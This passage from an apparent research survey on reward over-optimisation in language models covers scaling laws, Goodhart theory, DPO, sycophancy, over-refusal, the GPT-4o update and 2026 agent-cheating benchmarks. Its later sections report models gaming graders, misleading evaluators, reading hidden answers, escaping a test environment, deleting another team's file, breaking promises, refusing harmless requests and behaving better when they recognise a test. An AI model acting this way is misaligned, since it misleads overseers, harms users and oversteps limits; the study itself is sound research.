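Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. As the number of parameters grew, both constants changed smoothly for best-of-n, while for reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant and β fell. These trends made it possible to predict the peak for one size of reward model from the results for others.

More data helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693, and training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Training four times on the same comparisons helped little, giving a loss of 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

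A larger policy was no quicker to exploit the reward model's errors, although the researchers compared only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

It took far more KL divergence to improve a policy with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and also far more to over-optimise it. Some changes to a policy have nothing to do with the reward, so they increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The same divergence can therefore represent very different amounts of optimisation under different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though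 reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty acted like early stopping, because it made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

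### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

Even if a reward model's errors are random, the highest-scoring of many completions is likely to be one that the model overrates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

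But such errors don't necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The average true reward of completions with a given proxy score is then

E[X | proxy score] = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of true reward. More noise lowers that figure but never makes it negative, so more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for noise that is not normal but stays within narrow limits.

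Since their gold scores did fall, something else must have been happening, and they think it was mainly distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. On their interpretation, noise reduces α, and failures on unfamiliar text account for most of β.

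They also described a failure that their experiments did not cover, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result for independent noise also depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

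To do this, the policy slightly raises the total probability of completions with errors above some large t, to 1/t. Because each one adds at least t points, the average proxy reward rises by about one point or more. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare these completions were before.

Suppose the chance of a reward-model error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 100 then occur once in a million completions, and raising their share to 1% takes 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion, and raising their share to 0.01% takes only 0.002 nats. Each change raises the average error by at least one point, and the KL divergence needed per point falls towards zero as t grows. If the chance of an error above t is instead e^(−t), the same changes take about 0.94 nats at t = 100 and 1.00 nats at t = 10,000, so moving to rarer errors does not reduce the KL divergence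 needed.

By the same method, a policy can raise its reward-model score without limit while incurring almost no KL penalty. Its true reward stays about the same as the reference policy's, because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". A KL penalty cannot rule it out, although they note that training may not find such a policy.

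They also considered a simpler form of optimisation that keeps only completions scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to where it started, because the top scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality keeps growing as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper limit.

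Existing reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy raise its average reward much while staying close to the reference policy. Even if a policy produced the best text it found 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy. Stronger searches may find more high-scoring text, such as the gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found. But a high score alone does not make a tail heavy, because such text may also be extremely unlikely under the reference policy.

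If the errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores answers exactly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Keeping only answers that score above 1 raises average quality from 0 to 0.74, but raising the cutoff to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because 97% of the answers kept are then middling ones whose scores were raised by noise.

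In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and finds that the relation between them also matters. In one of its cases, where large errors tend to occur when quality is low, optimisation drives quality towards zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A developer who measures only the tail could therefore misjudge the danger.

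### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the best attainable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

In their theoretical model, each possible completion has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each completion is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no method can gain more than

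σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first of the proof's two parts shows that a small budget limits the gain, however good the reward model is. A policy that ignores rewards would receive normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, a policy within K nats of that one can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K).

The second part shows that a small dataset limits the gain, however large the budget is. M comparisons involve at most 2M completions, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other completion, so the expected reward of each of the others is just the mean. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the highest of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

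Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) completions to rank them fully. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable completions at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. When the budget and the dataset are both large, the gain is at least σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

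They conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). Developers miss improvements if the budget is smaller than this and risk over-optimisation if it is larger. The table shows the upper limit for p = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Comparisons | Budget at which data become the limit (nats) | Equivalent n | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.3σ |
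| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.5σ |

With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means ten times as many samples, but the maximum gain rises by only 14 to 32%. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. The rule may also set the budget slightly too high, because the gain guaranteed by the construction stops growing at a budget that rises by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

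The theory limits how much true quality can rise but does not explain why it then falls. In the theory, an ideal reward model gives each completion its expected true reward given the data, so unlabelled completions get an average score. Optimising these scores too hard would stop improving true quality but would not reduce it. With real reward models, true quality falls because they overrate some text that was not in their training data, instead of giving it an average score.

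To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They labelled 300 pairs of completions per prompt and increased the number of prompts from two to 1,000, which gave between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

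Curves based on √log M fitted these peaks closely. They explained 99.2% of the variation (R²) for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √M explained only 80%, and curves based on M only 57%. The fit was almost as good when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that solves the RLHF objective, and it remained good when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

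The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation and did slightly better than √log M on noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. These fits also concern the height of the peak, so they do not directly test the rule for setting K. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

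### Direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven strengths of KL constraint for each method and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the dataset's own.

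Win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. These results do not favour either formula.

When the constraint was weak, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two completions instead of an ever wider one.

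The cause may differ from ordinary RLHF, because DPO has no separate reward model to score unfamiliar text. In Song and colleagues' example, DPO moved probability to a completion that nobody had judged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that contradictory labels can allow the same failure. Suppose one label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives both equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest for any policy that gives A and B equal probability, including one that almost always writes an unjudged completion C.

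Because many solutions fit equally well, a model may end up with one that relies on a simple feature, such as length. Length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for smaller models and for models under a tighter KL constraint. But correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality, so length was not the only feature involved.

### Is over-optimisation unavoidable?

Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. Theory supports a weaker version of this claim. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to avoid reward hacking, whatever the environment and the true reward. A developer therefore cannot assume unlimited optimisation is safe.

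But quality does not always fall. Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, making each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which they describe as "common (albeit not universal)". In a simple example, a proxy close enough to the true reward led to the same final policy as the true reward itself, and the decline appeared only when the two rewards differed by more than a critical amount. The percentage depends on how they generated the environments, so it does not estimate how often the decline occurs in language models. Because their proxies were fixed formulas, the results also show that over-optimisation can occur without a learned reward.

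For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities as n increases: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Under their theorem, true quality changes direction at most once as n increases, provided that it changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. The theorem allows steady improvement, although they call the rise and fall "inevitable".

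The way developers use the scores also matters. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n produced a rise and then a fall on school mathematics problems, but a more pessimistic way of choosing among the samples kept improving as n grew. Results like this, or like those for the largest IPO model, cover only the range the researchers tested, and quality could still decline beyond it. Even so, Lambert's claim is too strong if it means that quality must fall in every run. Whether it falls depends on the reward model's errors, the method and the amount of optimisation.

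### What a gold model cannot show about people

Most of the precise evidence on over-optimisation in language models comes from experiments in which another model, called the gold model, stands in for people. These experiments measure how far a proxy reward model departs from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment could not capture a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. In one case, people who compared videos of a robot hand rewarded it for only appearing to grasp a ball. A proxy that copied those labels perfectly would have no error by the standard of a gold-model experiment.

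A gold model is also more consistent than a group of people. It always gives the same score to the same text, so its preferences contain no cycles and no disagreements between labellers with different values. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to their labels, but noise does not reproduce such disagreements.

The gold model may also share mistakes with the proxies. In the original experiment, they all used the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models may make the results misleading. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident answers, the gold score will keep rising as the policy becomes more overconfident. The gold model was trained on human comparisons of ordinary completions, so its scores become less trustworthy as a policy moves away from such text. Quality as judged by human readers could therefore peak earlier or later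 than the gold score does.

Lambert describes an experiment with human labels that gives some evidence that the effect is real. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other to check its progress. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This check could not detect a policy exploiting a bias common to both halves of the data, because that would have raised both scores.

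## Reward hacking observed in trained language models

Over-optimised policies often pad their answers, format them heavily, express unwarranted confidence, flatter the user, refuse requests needlessly and make persuasive but incorrect arguments. The over-optimisation curve doesn't show these behaviours because it averages over many prompts. Agents that use tools have also cheated on the task itself. Researchers call all of these reward hacking, though they disagree about what the term covers.

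### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

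Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

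The robot has only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that neither rates all policies the same nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. A language model chooses its words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so its set of possible policies is infinite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same.

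In single-turn RLHF, this means that every gap between two scores for a prompt must be the same positive multiple of the true gap, so ranking the answers perfectly isn't enough. Suppose three answers deserve 0, 1 and 3 points, and the reward model gives them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that writes the worst and best answers equally often averages 1.5 in both true and proxy reward. A policy that always writes the middle answer gets a higher proxy reward (2) but a lower true reward (1).

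Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable, even if policies with a low proxy reward are ignored. But the definition requires only that some worse policy has a higher proxy reward than a better one, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse. In the example, a policy that kept raising its proxy reward would eventually always write the best answer. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

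*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is naturally the reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a model that flatters its users is not reward hacking if its other improvements outweigh the harm from the flattery. Most experimenters use the term more loosely, to mean that a policy earns high reward without the intended quality.

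### Where the error comes from

A reward can be wrong because the reward model predicts human judgement incorrectly, because the human judgement was mistaken, or because a program computes the wrong thing. A developer can often tell which is the cause by showing the suspicious completions to people.

| Source of the error | What labellers think of the hacked completion | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
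| Reward model misreads people | they reject it | new labels on the policy's completions |
| People misjudge the completion | they approve it, but a careful check finds it wrong | more time, better tools or more expert labellers |
| Program scores the wrong thing | nobody asked them | a corrected program |

The gibberish that earned very high scores from a leading reward model belongs in the first row, and the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball belongs in the second. Collecting more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the fake grasp.

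In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case of a faulty reward program, which did not involve a learned reward. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. The program counted the targets correctly, but its designers had assumed that anyone collecting points would also be trying to win.

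Real cases often mix these errors, as when a reward model exaggerates labellers' mild preference for longer answers.

### Length, formatting and tone

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer completions. When they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, they reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the supervised model. But a language model judged the results, so the finding may reflect the judge's preference for long answers as much as the reward model's.

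Language models used as judges can strongly favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues varied only the instruction telling a version of GPT-4 how detailed its answers should be. Its win rate against its own standard answers, as judged by a language model, was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give more detail. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%.

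Language models can also exploit reward models through formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured features such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a marked preference for a format, which both best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of DPO then exploited. A developer who checks a random sample of labels could easily miss so few biased examples.

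The evidence linking labellers, reward models and policies is less direct for confident tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people who labelled preference data tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers prompted language models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found the corresponding bias in reward models, which tended to score answers with high stated confidence above those with low stated confidence, regardless of quality. Neither result shows how much of a deployed model's overconfidence comes from RLHF.

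### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 encouraged sycophancy. They collected common misconceptions, had a user state each one as fact, and compared how the model scored possible replies. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above one that only corrected the mistake 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the facts usually scored higher than the reply that agreed, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower almost half the time.

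People made the same mistake, though less often when the correction was well explained. Much of the error was already in the labels, since a reply in Anthropic's public preference data was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views, even after the researchers accounted for its other qualities.

Optimising against the preference model passed its bias towards sycophancy on to the output. When picking the best of many replies, the preference model chose more sycophantic ones by default than when it was first told that the user wanted the truth. It could evidently recognise a more truthful reply, but did not favour it enough without that instruction. RLHF was not the only source of sycophancy, which was also present before reinforcement learning began.

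### Over-refusal

A model that refuses harmless requests may have learned that refusing is safe. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing the developer's standard system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, cut full refusals to 14%. Those instructions therefore caused many of the refusals, but testing a finished model cannot show how many of the rest came from its reward model.

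*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the reward, though it used programs to compute the reward rather than a reward model trained on preferences. The researchers trained Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and refuse only the risky ones. Their simplest program scored the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, used only for evaluation, then judged which answers were hacks.

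| Training reward | Hacking rate, 2B model | Hacking rate, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Form and keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less, but under the first reward even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers than the supervised starting model in 54.9% of comparisons. Ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's hacking rate to 48.1%. Under both rewards, hacks were more common among answers whose reward had risen during training than among answers in general, so the policy had learned new faults and kept old ones.

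A more detailed reward did not always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for image evidence to the reward, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. A policy can pass such a check by naming plausible objects without using the image. In a separate experiment on charts, hacking fell when a language model judged whether the evidence matched the image.

### Answers that persuade while being wrong

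Flattery and padding are easy to spot once someone looks for them, but a policy can also learn to make its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave human evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

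After RLHF, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for question answering and 18.3 points for programming. The question-answering model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs more often passed the tests that evaluators came up with.

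For the questions, the reward came from a learned model. For the programs, it came from a few simple tests, which stood in for an evaluator who checks only the obvious cases. Any output that passed a shallow check earned the reward, so training favoured outputs with faults that such a check would miss, even though nobody had rewarded deception as such. The short time limit makes the effect larger than it would be with unhurried experts, but the limit is not unusual, since Skywork's labellers worked just as quickly.

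This is a worse problem than padding because the usual remedy, labelling the policy's latest outputs, can reinforce it. If evaluators cannot see the mistakes, the reward model gets more examples of convincing errors marked as good answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

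OpenAI trained the model with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The new version combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

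The update passed most of its checks. It generally scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran its usual safety evaluations. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

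Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, the model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company watched early use over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

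OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to change training and the system prompt to steer the model away from sycophancy, and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

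The reward in this case was learned, and the fault lay at least partly in the human judgements. Many users liked the answers in the moment, which is also why the A/B test failed as a safeguard. It measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it shared the reward's mistakes and could not reveal them.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of events. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so those ratings may have been the main cause or only one of several.

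### How often agents cheat in 2026

Recent measurements mostly concern agents that use tools, and a program usually checks whether they succeeded. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

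Cheating can greatly inflate benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, which a model passes by submitting a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the remaining passes, they looked up published solutions or read the string from the test system's files. The strictest of three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

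In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models cheat much less. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results for the Claude and Grok models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

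| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences between developers are at least as striking as any trend over time. The benchmark in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was bad conduct, but it doesn't necessarily exploit an error in a reward.

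Comparisons between successive models give more direct evidence of progress. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from how it chose pretraining text to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

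A low rate of cheating on a test may also mean that the model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests Anthropic's models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53% of runs, but Fable 5.2 did so in only 7%. The author calls these quick experiments very tentative, and they cover a single environment with an unusually obvious cue.

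Across all of the author's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chances to skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluate them, reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Such figures depend heavily on which shortcuts a test offers and what its designers count as cheating. They are also weak evidence of whether a model pads its answers, flatters users or makes persuasive errors, because an agent that never edits a test file may still have learned from people's ratings to flatter. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately.

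### Models that reason about the grader

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have looked for what they call reward-seeking, a necessary part of the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about. A reward-seeking model represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit, without any reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores highly. Ordinary evaluations cannot then distinguish it from a model that does what its developers want.

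*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the accompanying paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a way to separate the two. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one behaviour and a developer that preferred the opposite, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then does what the grader in its documents preferred, the model is reward-seeking. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

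They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish the job only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
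|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading documents that described a grader that rewards completion. Across 14 coding evaluations, its tendency to follow the grader's preferences also rose during training, while its tendency to follow other authorities changed comparatively little. The same method had a much larger effect on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward-hack. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

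Reading a model's reasoning would miss some reward-seeking. On evaluations that target this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of the two o3 checkpoints' transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model can also guess wrongly about what will score well. OpenAI describes cases in which a model correctly recognised a safety evaluation but concluded that following dangerous instructions would earn a good score, when it was meant to refuse.

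These results apply most directly to programmed rewards, because the invented documents described a grader of the kind used for verifiable rewards. The checkpoints were not finished products, and the rise during training appeared on only some tasks. However, the definition of a grader also includes learned reward models. A policy with an accurate understanding of a reward model could look for its errors directly instead of finding them by chance through sampling.

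## Held-out accuracy and reward model benchmarks

Before using a reward model to train a policy, developers usually check its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the chosen completion the higher score:

accuracy = (pairs with r_chosen > r_rejected) / (all pairs)

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

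### The limit that label noise sets

People often disagree about which completion is better, so no reward model can match every label. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each labeller independently matches it with probability p. Two labellers agree if they both match the majority or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

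The solution is p = 0.84, so a perfect reward model, which always gives the majority view, would match a single labeller's choice only 84% of the time. For any agreement rate a, the maximum accuracy is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally contentious. Labellers would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, but in that case a perfect model would match only 73% of labels. The limit is between 73% and 84%, so the 70% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models was better than it looks.

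Noise also makes reward models look more alike. If p is 0.84, a model that matches the majority view 80% of the time scores 70% on single labels, and one that matches it 90% of the time scores 77%.

The limit on held-out accuracy varies between datasets. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, put agreement on Anthropic's public preference data at about 63%, which implies a limit between 63% and 76%. A developer who doesn't know the agreement rate can't tell whether an accuracy of 70% is poor or close to the limit.

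One remedy is to have labellers settle their disagreements. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports written by AI models, three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports for each task. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team discarded the cases that remained unsettled. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases on which people differ most. Many benchmarks avoid such disagreements by using questions with checkable answers.

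### RewardBench and RM-Bench

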